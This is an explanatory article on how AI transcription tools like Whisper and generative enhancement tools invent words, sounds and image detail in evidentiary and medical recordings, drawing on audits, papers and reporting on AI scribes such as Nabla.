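# Invented Content in AI-Transcribed and AI-Enhanced Recordings Used as Evidence

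## How a model fills in what a recording lacks

An evidentiary recording is any sound or image file that people later use to settle what somebody said or did. Examples include emergency calls, covert recordings, police interviews, body-camera footage, surveillance stills and recorded medical consultations. Many are of poor quality because a hidden microphone sits under a coat, a caller holds the phone away from her mouth, or a shop camera records a face in thirty pixels and then compresses the file. Software now often processes this material before a person examines it. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text, and enhancement tools clean up sound or sharpen pictures. Many of these tools use generative models, which learn the usual patterns of speech or images from large collections and can then produce new examples. These models can add words, sounds and visual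 details that no microphone or camera captured. This is usually called hallucination, meaning fluent text, clear sound or sharp detail in a model's output that the recording does not support.

In an indistinct recording, listeners cannot reliably make out some or all of the speech without help. An unintelligible span is a stretch that even careful listeners cannot reliably interpret, because the surviving sound fits several sentences about equally well. Such spans occur in ordinary material. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) examined clips from recorded company earnings calls, selecting those on which seven speech recognisers disagreed most. The study excluded every clip that the original dataset labelled inaudible, but its human arbitrator still marked 14 percent of the remaining clips as inaudible.

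When a span of speech is unintelligible, transcription software can guess the words, leave them out, or mark the span as unintelligible. Current recognisers mostly guess. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, on five-minute extracts from thirteen young British men, each wearing a microphone in a quiet room. The three linguists could not settle on a reading in 69 places. The software printed words for 57 of these and left out the other twelve without any sign that speech was missing.

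### Prior and likelihood

Two quantities, the prior and the likelihood, explain most of this behaviour. The prior is what a model or a person expects before considering the recording. The likelihood is how well a candidate word or image would account for the recorded signal.

Engineers once built speech recognisers from two parts, an acoustic model and a language model. Jurafsky and Martin (2007), in an early draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the recogniser as treating the sound O as a garbled version of some sentence W and searching for the sentence that maximises P(O|W) × P(W). The acoustic model supplies P(O|W), the likelihood of the sound given the sentence. The language model supplies P(W), the prior probability of the sentence, from counts of how words follow one another in a large body of text. Their sample candidates include "If music be the food of love" and "If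 music be the foot of dove". The two sound much alike, so the recogniser rejects the second mainly because of its low prior.

Suppose a span of audio could hold either of two phrases, a common one with a prior probability of 0.9 and a rare one with a prior of 0.1, and the speaker used the rare one. The probability of each phrase given the audio is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the total for both phrases. If the audio is clear and fits the rare phrase 100 times better, the rare phrase scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the common phrase scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The rare phrase then has a probability of 10/10.9, or 0.92, and the model writes what the speaker said. If the audio is noisy and fits the rare phrase only 1.5 times better, the scores are 0.15 and 0.9, and the rare phrase has a probability of 0.14. The model then writes the common phrase, even though the audio fits the rare one slightly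 better. For the model to write the rare phrase, the audio would have to fit it more than 9 times better.

The transcript does not show whether the model chose the common phrase because of the audio or because of its prior. A confidence score helps less than one might hope. If the prior gives the common phrase a probability of 0.9 and the recording fits both phrases equally well, the score is still 0.9, which looks like a confident result but contains no information from the recording.

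A recogniser needs a prior to choose between phrases that sound alike. If the priors are accurate, a model that always writes the common phrase when the audio is useless will be right nine times in ten, which is good enough for dictation or video captions. But when a recording is used as evidence, the question is what one person said on one occasion, and the model learned its prior from other people's speech. People who call an ambulance, or who talk in a car they do not know is bugged, may well say unusual things.

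Newer recognisers no longer keep the two parts separate. As Harrington and colleagues explain, a single network now learns to map sound to words from enormous sets of audio paired with transcripts. In one widely used design, an encoder turns the audio into a series of numerical summaries and a decoder writes the text piece by piece. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the decoder "essentially a conditional language model". The probability of each new piece depends on the audio and on the text already written, p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X), where X is the audio and the y's are the pieces of text. The network learns a prior from its training transcripts without anyone building one in. The arithmetic above therefore describes how expectation influences such a system, though the system does not literally carry out that calculation. In this design, a wrong word can also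 affect the words that follow, because it becomes part of their context.

The hallucinations that Barański and colleagues collected largely match what this account predicts. When the audio provides little information, recognisers tend to produce stock phrases. On average, a recogniser's ten most common invented phrases made up 55 percent of its inventions. "You", "okay", "thank you" and "good" appeared on all seven recognisers' top-ten lists.

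### One recorded pixel, many possible scenes

Pictures have the same problem, and it is easier to see there. Suppose a camera stores a single pixel of brightness 100, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a tool must replace it with four smaller ones. The recorded value is an average over a patch of the scene. The patch may have been an even grey (100, 100, 100, 100), or it may have held a sharp edge between black and light (0, 0, 200, 200). These are two of about 8.75 million combinations of four whole-number values that average to exactly 100, and the pixel alone is not enough to distinguish them. Neighbouring pixels help a little because edges usually continue, but that is already an expectation about pictures.

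Many different detailed pictures can shrink to the same blurry one. This one-to-many problem grows quickly with magnification, because a tool that enlarges a picture 32 times in each direction has to produce 1,024 pixels for every one recorded. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the consequence with faces. Its program searched the output of a generative model for realistic faces that, when shrunk, matched a blurry picture. It found several visibly different faces for the same blurry picture, and without the true picture, any of them could plausibly have been the source.

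That result means that shrinking a sharpened image and comparing it with the original cannot confirm that the added detail is correct. An image that fails the comparison is certainly wrong, but one that passes is only one of many pictures the camera could have been looking at. Menon and colleagues describe the missing detail as something that must be "imagined".

### Why the wrong answer comes out sharp

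Older image-sharpening networks had to fill in the same missing detail, and the result was usually blurry. Engineers trained them to minimise mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the output and the true image. When several sharp pictures fit the input, the output with the lowest expected error is their average, weighted by probability, and averaging different pictures blurs the details.

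Suppose the true value of a pixel is 0 or 200 with equal probability. A tool that outputs 100 is off by 100 either way, so its mean squared error is 100², or 10,000. A tool that picks 0 or 200 at random is right half the time and off by 200 the other half, so its mean squared error is 200²/2, or 20,000, which is twice as high. Yet the random tool's output looks right, because 0 and 200 occur in such a picture and 100 never does.

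Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that the conflict is general. They define distortion as how far a restored image is from the original, and perceptual quality as how much it looks like a natural image, whether or not it resembles the original. Formally, perceptual quality is how close the best possible judge comes to guessing at random when trying to tell restored images from real ones. Beyond a certain point, an algorithm can improve one only by giving up some of the other, however distortion is measured. When it is measured by squared error, they also showed that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error. A tool that draws its answer at random from the possibilities, each according to its probability given the recording, has exactly twice the minimum error, as with the 10,000 and 20,000 above.

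Between the two extremes, *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the tradeoff between error and realism as a formula that Freirich and colleagues proved in 2021: D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})². Here P is the permitted distance between the distribution of outputs and that of real images, and D(P) is the smallest squared error possible within that limit. D* is the smallest squared error possible without the limit, and P* is the distance for the blurry average. In the example, D* is 10,000 and P* is 100. A tool that answers 50 or 150 at random halves the distance to 50, and its error is 10,000 + 50², or 12,500. Removing the remaining distance adds another 7,500 to the error, three times as much as the first half added.

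Giving the single most probable image, instead of averaging or sampling at random, does not necessarily avoid the dilemma. Blau and Michaeli tried this on a mix of handwritten-digit images and blank images, to which they added noise. As the noise increased, more of the outputs were blank. Prior probability favoured the blank image, as it had favoured the common phrase. Every handwritten digit is slightly different, so each has a tiny prior probability, whereas all the blank images are identical, so their probabilities combine.

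Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, extended the argument from the size of the errors to their unpredictability. The uncertainty that the recording leaves about the true image is U = e^(2h/d)/(2πe), where h is the entropy of the true image given the recording (roughly, how many different images remain possible) and d is the number of values in the image. The uncertainty of a restoration's errors is at least U for any method, and at least 2U if the result is perfectly realistic. If the damage to a picture is fully reversible, U is zero and perfect realism need not add uncertainty.

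These theorems concern averages over many images and constrain only tools that are already near the limit, so a vendor's claim that a new version is both sharper and more accurate than the last may well be true. But when Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution algorithms, none combined high realism with low distortion on any of the six distortion measures they tried. Blur shows a viewer roughly where the candidate images differed, while a sharp image drawn from the same candidates hides those differences, and its sharpness doesn't indicate whether it is correct.

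### Filtering, rescaling and generative enhancement

Some kinds of enhancement don't invent content. Filtering changes the values that the device captured, for instance by raising the contrast or turning down a band of frequencies that is mostly hum. It can still make parts of a recording worse. *Image Processing Guidelines*, which the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) publishes for forensic practitioners, illustrates how an adjustment that brings out shadows and highlights degrades the midtones.

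Rescaling changes the number of pixels in an image by a fixed rule. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) describes the common rules. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies an adjacent pixel, bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of four neighbours, and bicubic interpolation takes one of sixteen. These methods can also mislead, since nearest neighbour gives an enlarged round tyre a jagged outline and bilinear may put a faint halo around hard edges. But every new value is calculated from recorded values nearby, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The guide states that enlargement adds no detail that the original lacked.

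Generative enhancement produces new image or sound content from learned patterns. It includes super-resolution when a model supplies the missing values in an image with more pixels than the camera recorded. Rescaling by bicubic interpolation calculates each new pixel from sixteen others using a formula, whereas a generative tool also draws on a training set of other people's photographs. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) warns that results vary with that training data and may misrepresent a person's age or racial features. It calls what these tools add "artificial pixel information". The earlier SWGDE guide was cautious about machine-learning interpolation because an examiner may struggle to establish which steps the software applied and to repeat them.

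Speech enhancement methods also differ in the errors they make. *ArtiFree* (2025) contrasts predictive enhancement, which mainly distorts or suppresses existing speech, with enhancement by diffusion models (generators that remove noise step by step), which can insert or replace speech sounds, especially when the noise is heavy. *Grounded Decoding for Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Adaptive Code-Space Grounding* (2026) attributes such errors to a strong prior, which can override ambiguous acoustic evidence and produce fluent speech with the wrong content. In *PASE*, Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish linguistic hallucination, which changes the speaker's words, from acoustic hallucination, which changes whose voice it seems to be and so could make a recording unfit for identifying the speaker even if every word is preserved.

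### Hallucination and ordinary mishearing

Speech recognisers also make a simpler kind of mistake, mishearing, in which the wrong words resemble the sounds on the recording. Harrington and colleagues found "gum" transcribed as "gun", and "Leicester" as "less time". Hallucinated words don't correspond to any sounds on the recording. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that contains both errors. A speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and the transcript began with "Take the bread and add butter" and went on to a sentence about a mixing bowl. "Take" for "pick" is a mishearing, while the sentence about the mixing bowl is a hallucination.

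Researchers draw the line between mishearing and hallucination in different places. Barański and colleagues told their annotators to mark only text with no phonetic correspondence to the audio. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, count fluent text that departs substantially from the topic as hallucination. In one of their examples, a speaker said that many things about birds "still look like a dinosaur", and a recogniser rendered this as things about "her" that "look like a diamond sword". Much of that would pass as a mishearing under the phonetic test, since "diamond sword" sounds fairly close to "dinosaur". The definition used here depends on whether the recording supports the words, which is a matter of degree. In the clear cases, a listener who goes back to the audio finds nothing that could have given rise to the text.

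Mishearings are no less serious. In the British recordings, just over a quarter of the substituted words fitted the sentence and sounded similar to what was said, but changed the meaning. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". Such an error can be harder to catch than an absurd one, particularly for a reviewer who reads the transcript while listening. Priming occurs when a suggested word or context changes what a person then hears or sees. In the terms used above, it raises the listener's prior. If a suggestion raises the prior for the rare phrase from 0.1 to 0.5, the same noisy audio leaves the phrase with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.14.

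A model's failure to follow the audio only partly explains hallucination. Sayed and colleagues took two recognisers and disabled their processing layers one at a time. Bypassing a middle layer changed little. Bypassing the last layer of the encoder, the part that processes the sound, ruined the output on most recordings, producing garble or endless repetition. An AI judge classified 354 outputs from the researchers' various interventions and found no fluent invention. They conclude that failure to follow the audio is necessary but not sufficient for hallucination, and they leave open where fluent invention arises. Neither recogniser used the encoder-decoder design described earlier, so the result may not apply to it.

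### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER), the standard score for a recogniser, barely reflects these distinctions. An evaluator lines up the recogniser's output with a reference transcript, the best available human transcript of the same recording, and counts substitutions (one word replaces another), deletions (a spoken word is missing) and insertions (the output has a word that the reference lacks). WER is the total number of these errors divided by the number of words in the reference.

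Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a telephone call in which the speaker said "I um the phone is I left the portable phone upstairs last night". The machine transcribed this as "I got it to the fullest I love to portable form of stores last ...". That is six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against thirteen reference words, a word error rate (WER) of 76.9 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because insertions count as errors but do not add to the number of reference words.

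Each error counts the same, however much it changes the meaning. Harrington and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I was at home". The versions "He was at home" (a substitution), "I was home" (a deletion) and "I was not at home" (an insertion) all score 25 percent, though a detective would not treat them as equivalent. The reference transcript can also be wrong, because it is somebody's reading of the recording. Barański and colleagues report that their annotators often flagged errors in the transcripts supplied with the earnings calls, which the arbitrator had to correct before scoring began.

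A low WER is therefore only weak evidence that a transcript contains no invented words. In the earnings calls, the scores of clips with hallucinations overlapped heavily with those of clips without, and some transcripts with hallucinations had a WER as low as 6.25 percent, or one error per sixteen words. Invention can be measured more cleanly in recordings that contain no speech, because the correct transcript is empty. *AURA* (2026) counts how often a recogniser outputs any text for such recordings. When a recording does contain speech, finding the invented words requires comparing the transcript with the audio span by span.

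## Sentences that Whisper added to recorded speech

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 and let anyone download it. Four years later it is still the most widely used open speech recogniser. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counted about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, large-v3, against 568,000 for its nearest open rival.

### The AphasiaBank audit

In spring 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the first large outside test of how often Whisper invents speech. They used recordings from AphasiaBank, part of Carnegie Mellon University's TalkBank project. The recordings are interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that follows a brain injury, often a stroke) and with a control group without it. The interviewees talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described series of pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of English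 speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, averaging ten seconds. Speakers with aphasia supplied 5,335 of the segments and the control group 7,805.

The researchers sent every segment to OpenAI's online Whisper service twice, in April and in May. They reasoned that Whisper would transcribe the spoken words the same way both times, but that invented words would change. In the peanut-butter example above, the April transcript went on to mention a mixing bowl, and the May transcript sticks dipped in egg wash. A program picked out the segments whose two transcripts differed by several words or word parts and ran longer than the reference transcript, and the researchers then checked these by hand.

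They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. Of these, 125 produced invented text in both runs and 62 in only one, so 312 of the 26,280 single-sentence transcripts, or 1.2 percent, were faulty. If errors occur independently at that rate, the transcript of a recording with a hundred such segments, about 17 minutes long, has a 70 percent chance of containing at least one. Fortune (2024) reported that a University of Michigan researcher had found hallucinations in eight of every ten Whisper transcripts of public meetings. It also reported that medical centres were rushing to adopt Whisper-based tools, although OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains".

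Koenecke and colleagues sorted the 312 transcripts by the harm the invented text could cause if someone mistook it for the speaker's words. They put 19 percent under violence, which also covered sexual content and stereotypes. Another 13 percent contained false associations, such as made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8 percent contained false authority, such as a video presenter's sign-off. Some transcripts belonged to more than one group, and 38 percent belonged to at least one.

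In one segment, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added several sentences, including one about "a terror knife so he killed a number of people". In another, it added "Thank you for watching!" to an unfinished sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince. The 38 percent figure is based on the researchers' reading of the text, since nobody had used these transcripts to make decisions. But they point out that a reader can often correct a mishearing, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins". The transcript alone would give a reader no reason to suspect that Whisper had invented the killings.

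Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of those from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers matched by age, gender, race, education, sight and hearing, at 1.8 percent against 1.1 percent. They suspected that pauses caused the gap. No speech was detectable in 41 percent of the running time of the aphasia segments, compared with 15 percent for the control segments.

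The evidence on pauses is weaker than that contrast suggests. Within the aphasia group, segments with hallucinations averaged 42.4 percent non-vocal sound, and segments without them averaged 40.6 percent. In the control group, the averages were 16.2 and 15.4 percent. The researchers also fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Its coefficients imply that an increase from 15 to 41 percent non-vocal sound raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28 percent, whereas ten additional spoken words raise them by about 75 percent. Pauses probably contribute, but they don't account for most of the hallucinations.

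The researchers also tested services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable hallucinations in the 187 segments, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. This comparison favoured the other vendors because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed, and another recogniser may fail on different ones. Even closely related models fail on different audio. Zolkepli collected clips on which Whisper large-v3 got stuck repeating itself, and a slimmed-down version called turbo did the same on only 17.2 percent of them.

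In spring 2023, 83 percent of Whisper's transcripts of the 187 segments contained inventions. In December, only 12 of the segments still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, which the researchers attributed to updates OpenAI made in late November. They also reran a random sample of 250 segments and found one new hallucination.

### How the decoder continues past the speech

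Whisper has the encoder-decoder design described earlier. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains how it processes a recording in 30-second windows, padding anything shorter to that length. The software first measures the energy of the sound in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 sets of measurements per window. The encoder summarises these measurements, and the decoder uses the summary to produce a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or control markers. At each step, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and it stops when it selects an end-of-transcript marker.

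Suppose a speaker breaks off after "and", and five seconds of room noise follow. After writing "and", the decoder should choose the end marker, but it could choose any word in its vocabulary instead. The noise doesn't favour any particular word, and it is weak evidence for stopping because people pause in the middle of sentences. The decoder therefore relies more than usual on the text so far, and text that ends in "and" usually continues. If it chooses a word instead of the end marker, it can go on to write a complete grammatical sentence.

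The sentence that Whisper adds depends on its training data. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that came with transcripts. Some of the transcripts were video subtitles, which can include lines that nobody speaks, such as a credit to the subtitler. During development, Whisper tended to add plausible but almost always incorrect names for the people speaking. Radford and colleagues traced this to transcripts that name each speaker, and they corrected it by briefly training the model further on transcripts that do not. The training data also included segments without speech, for which the correct output was a no-speech marker, but OpenAI used only a sample of these segments.

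Repetition loops also come from the decoder's use of its own output. Each time a phrase repeats, another repetition becomes more likely. For long recordings, Whisper also gives the decoder the text of the previous window as context, so an error can carry over from one window to the next. Supplying this context reduced the average word error rate across seven test sets from 10.2 to 10.0 percent, but raised it from 4.6 to 6.2 percent on one of them. When Radford and colleagues introduced Whisper, they listed both loops and "complete hallucination" among its known faults.

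### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

On this account, Whisper should often produce text for audio with no speech in it, and the wording should reflect its training data more than the sound. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested this with large-v3 on 301,317 files in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. About 84 percent of the files came from AudioSet, a large collection of sound from YouTube, and the rest were from three smaller collections or were artificial noise or pure silence. The researchers used the collections' labels to remove all music and any files that could contain speech, other human voices or singing. Whisper produced text for 121,378 files, or 40.3 percent, not counting outputs that consisted only of punctuation or symbols.

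"Thank you" made up a quarter of these hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another tenth. A credit to the Amara.org subtitling community appeared in the transcripts of more than 500 files.

The researchers then took 200 of the sounds and cut or joined them to fixed lengths. Whisper produced text for 52 percent of the sounds at one second, 12 percent at ten seconds, 27 percent at twenty and 62 percent at thirty. At every length, fewer than a third of the hallucinations matched what Whisper had written for the same sound at its original length, so the particular sound evidently has little effect on which words appear.

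Another of their experiments is closer to a recording that might serve as evidence. They took 80 short clips of speech that Whisper transcribed without error and added other sounds before the speech, after it or on both sides, which gave 416,000 test files. With one second of added sound, 0.3 percent of the transcripts contained a loop or a known stock phrase. With ten seconds, 11.9 percent did, and with thirty seconds, 44.5 percent. Silence had nearly as large an effect as sound, with rates of 17.1 and 21.1 percent respectively over all lengths. These counts leave out invented sentences that were neither loops nor on the researchers' list of stock phrases. A hidden recorder that runs for hours may capture long stretches of silence or background sound around a few minutes of talk.

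### Why fluent inventions pass the built-in checks

Whisper calculates three scores that are meant to catch bad output. One is the average log-probability, the mean of the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Whisper treats an average below −1 as a failure, which means a typical probability below about 0.37 per token. Another is the compression ratio, which measures how far a standard file-compression program can shrink the text. Repeated phrases shrink a great deal, so a ratio above 2.4 also counts as a failure. After either failure, Whisper tries again at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The temperature starts at 0 and rises in steps of 0.2 to a maximum of 1.

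The remaining score is the probability of the no-speech marker. Radford and colleagues found that this score was not reliable enough alone, so Whisper treats a segment as silent only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1. OpenAI's *Bugfix*, a later correction to the code, confirms that the second condition is required.

A stock phrase easily passes all of these checks. Suppose the decoder writes "Thank you for watching!" as five tokens. It gives the first a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.95, because they are predictable once "Thank" is there. The average log-probability is (ln 0.2 + 4 × ln 0.95)/5, or −0.36, which is well above the limit. OpenAI's *Create transcription*, the manual page for its transcription service, shows a similar average, −0.29, in its sample output for the sentence "The beach was a popular spot on a hot summer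 day." The invented phrase also passes the compression test because it is short and has no repetition. Because its average log-probability is acceptable, Whisper keeps it even if the no-speech probability is 0.9.

The scores are not independent evidence either, because the decoder that writes the text also supplies the no-speech probability, as Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala note in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). They discarded output whenever that probability exceeded 0.6, and large-v3 still produced text for 76 percent of the clips in UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises. Whisper's actual rule appears to let more text through. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) used both thresholds to define hallucination and reported a rate of 95 percent on the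 same collection, though other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

The retries may also explain why the inventions in the AphasiaBank audit differed between runs. Koenecke and colleagues had set the temperature to 0, which should give almost the same transcript every time. But according to OpenAI's manual, a setting of 0 lets the service raise the temperature automatically until the output meets certain thresholds. Text that changed between April and May had therefore probably failed a check at least once. A stock phrase generated with high confidence would pass at the first attempt and come out the same in both runs, so the audit's method would miss it. The researchers acknowledge that they probably undercounted for this reason, and the hallucinations they missed may be the ones that Whisper's checks are least able to catch.

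Other settings help only a little. One option makes Whisper skip long silences when it detects a possible hallucination, but it is off by default, according to documentation hosted on Mintlify. When Barański and colleagues switched it on, the share of transcripts with a loop or stock phrase fell from 19.5 to 14.7 percent at best.

Barański and colleagues also tried beam search, which follows several candidate transcripts in parallel and keeps the one with the highest overall probability. Radford and colleagues had recommended using five candidates to reduce loops. When Barański and colleagues went from one candidate to five, loops stayed at about 15 percent of transcripts, but the share with stock phrases rose from about 5 to 15 percent. A search for the most probable text tends to find common phrases when the audio provides little evidence for other words, much as the most probable image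 in the earlier example was blank.

Some installations don't have these checks. Zolkepli found that vLLM, a program companies use to run models for many users at once, offers none of the three thresholds.

Published hallucination rates for large-v3 on audio without speech vary widely, partly because researchers use different sounds and count different things. *AURA*, for instance, reports two rates for the same clips.

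| Study | Audio | What counts | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 sounds, noises and silences | Any letters or digits | 40.3% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 800 environmental sounds | Any text left after the no-speech check | 44.3% |
| *AURA* | City noises | Text left after normalisation | 89.2% |
| *AURA* | City noises | Any raw output | 98.0% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | Words | 61.9% |
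| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |

The chance that a transcript contains invented words depends heavily on how much of the recording is speech, and none of these figures gives that chance for an ordinary transcript. Zolkepli searched several collections for long loops of repeated text and for words where a separate speech detector found no speech. These appeared in 54.7 percent of AudioSet clips but only 0.41 percent of clips from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but consists of segments trimmed to the speech. A vendor's tests on trimmed speech will therefore show few hallucinations, even though the recogniser may produce many more on a detective's untrimmed recording.

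### Where in the network the audio loses its influence

Two studies from 2026 looked for the cause inside the recognisers. In the layer-by-layer experiment described earlier, Sayed and colleagues mainly measured the share of transcripts that had no four-word sequence in common with the reference. Bypassing the last encoder layer raised that share by 94 to 99 percentage points in one recogniser and by 42 to 88 points in the other, depending on the recording conditions. Bypassing any one middle layer raised it by at most 8.5 points. The last layers are also where individual letters become easy to identify from the encoder's output.

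But the output was either garble, such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", or loops, so the experiment identifies only a precondition for hallucination. Fluent inventions were rare in these two recognisers even in normal operation. The four-word test flagged 301 transcripts, and an AI judge classified only nine of them as fluent inventions.

In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined a newer design in which a language model trained on text writes the transcript. A speech encoder processes the audio, and a connecting network converts the result into a form that the language model accepts. The researchers built a small recogniser of this kind from Whisper's encoder and a language model with 135 million parameters, and trained it on 100 hours of audiobooks.

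They then switched off parts of the language model one at a time and measured how much the probability of each invented word changed. The attention modules, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next, had a larger effect than the other main component. For words that the speaker had said, attention went mostly to text in the early layers and increasingly to audio in the later ones. For invented words, it went overwhelmingly to text in every layer. This is direct evidence for the account above, at least in one small model. When the researchers added timing information from the sound and layers that draw on the audio separately, inserted words fell from 3.7 to 0.7 percent of the reference transcript, as one would expect if too little attention to the audio was part of the cause.

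Yan and colleagues also report that larger language models invented more. As model size increased from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the hallucination rate rose from 8.7 to 12.8 percent, even though WER on the same recordings fell from 6.6 to 4.7 percent. The paper defines the hallucination rate as invented words divided by reference words and counts invented words as a kind of insertion, so the hallucination rate should never exceed the insertion rate. Yet the paper reports a hallucination rate of 52 percent and an insertion rate of 3.7 percent for the original recogniser. If the hallucination rate is instead a share of some smaller group of errors, it could rise while the number of invented words falls. These numbers therefore don't establish that stronger language models bring stronger priors, though the idea is plausible.

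### Recognisers since 2023

OpenAI's newer commercial models do better than whisper-1, the Whisper service that Koenecke and colleagues tested. According to an OpenAI figure reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API*, the December 2025 model gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced 89 percent fewer hallucinations than whisper-1. GPT-Transcribe, released in July 2026, had an error rate of 8.98 percent on recordings from real settings in nine languages, compared with 15.21 percent for whisper-1, according to IT之家's *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026). These rates cover all errors and don't show how many are inventions.

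The downloadable versions of Whisper have improved more slowly. Zolkepli ran three of them on 1,168 clips of non-speech sound, without the usual retries. Large-v2, from December 2022, wrote words for 98.8 percent of the clips, large-v3 for 89.9 percent and turbo for 80.7 percent.

Other companies' recognisers now invent text too, and may always have done so. All seven in the earnings-call study produced stock phrases. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, tested recent recognisers on files that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2 percent of the files, and FunASR for 29.3 percent. These rates are lower than most of the large-v3 rates in the table, but the tests used different files, so the rates don't show which recogniser is safer.

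Older models also stay in use after better ones appear. OpenAI now publishes a guide for moving from whisper-1 to GPT-Transcribe, but its manual still includes instructions for whisper-1. Zolkepli says the downloadable versions of Whisper remain popular mainly because they have a permissive licence and cover 99 languages. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 has a lower average word error rate than Whisper large-v3 in the 25 languages it covers (8.1 against 9.9 percent), but it does not transcribe any others.

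## Clinical notes and reconstructed scans

In October 2024, the Associated Press published *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an investigation into the use of Whisper to write up medical consultations. It drew on interviews with more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers. One engineer found invented text in about half of the more than 100 hours of transcripts he analysed, and a developer found it in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. One transcript included an invented medicine, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

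These counts are for whole transcripts, so they are naturally higher than the AphasiaBank rate of about 1 percent of segments. They are also informal, and the article doesn't link them to medical recordings. Consultations are confidential, so the reporters could not establish how often invented text reached patients' records.

Their main example was Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States that sells an AI scribe. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to edit and approve. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using Nabla's Whisper-based tool. The company estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits.

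### Why deleted audio matters

Nabla's tool erased the original recordings, for what its chief technology officer, Martin Raison, called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the Associated Press, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." If a transcript contains the sentence "She stopped taking the tablets in March", the patient may have said this, or the recogniser may have produced it while she sat in silence and the doctor typed. Anyone who has the recording can find out by listening to a few seconds of it. Without the recording, a reader can still judge whether a patient is likely to say such a thing, but not how well the words fit the sound. The only other evidence is the memory of the people in the room, which the note itself may influence.

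Nabla replied within days. In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, Raison and Humeau argued that storing every consultation by default would "raise more ethics and privacy problems than it would solve". Clinicians could keep the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient consented. A California legislator also had privacy concerns. She told the Associated Press that she had refused to let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with outside companies.

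Raison and Humeau also described several safeguards. Nabla had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical audio. Its software split each draft note into individual facts and used a language model to check them against the transcript and other information about the patient. The clinician then reviewed the note while the visit was still fresh in memory. They wrote that in nine million consultations, nobody had reported hallucination as a significant issue.

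The fact check can catch something the software adds when it summarises the transcript. But if the recogniser has already put an invented sentence into the transcript, that sentence will count as supported unless it conflicts with the patient's other information. The lack of complaints is also weak evidence, because clinicians can report only the errors they notice.

Nabla (2024) then ran its model on the 187 AphasiaBank segments for which Whisper had invented text, and its reviewers found no hallucinations. This test has the same weakness as the audit's comparison with other vendors. By December 2023, Whisper itself no longer invented text for most of these segments.

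### From consultation to signed note

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes how OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, usually documents consultations. A phone records the consultation, a speech recogniser transcribes it, and a large language model turns the transcript into a structured note. The draft appears in the patient's record within a minute, and the doctor reviews and signs it. The system deletes the audio after a week, long before most complaints or lawsuits would begin.

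Some errors in an AI scribe's notes come from the speech it records. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes, and the other repeated 12.

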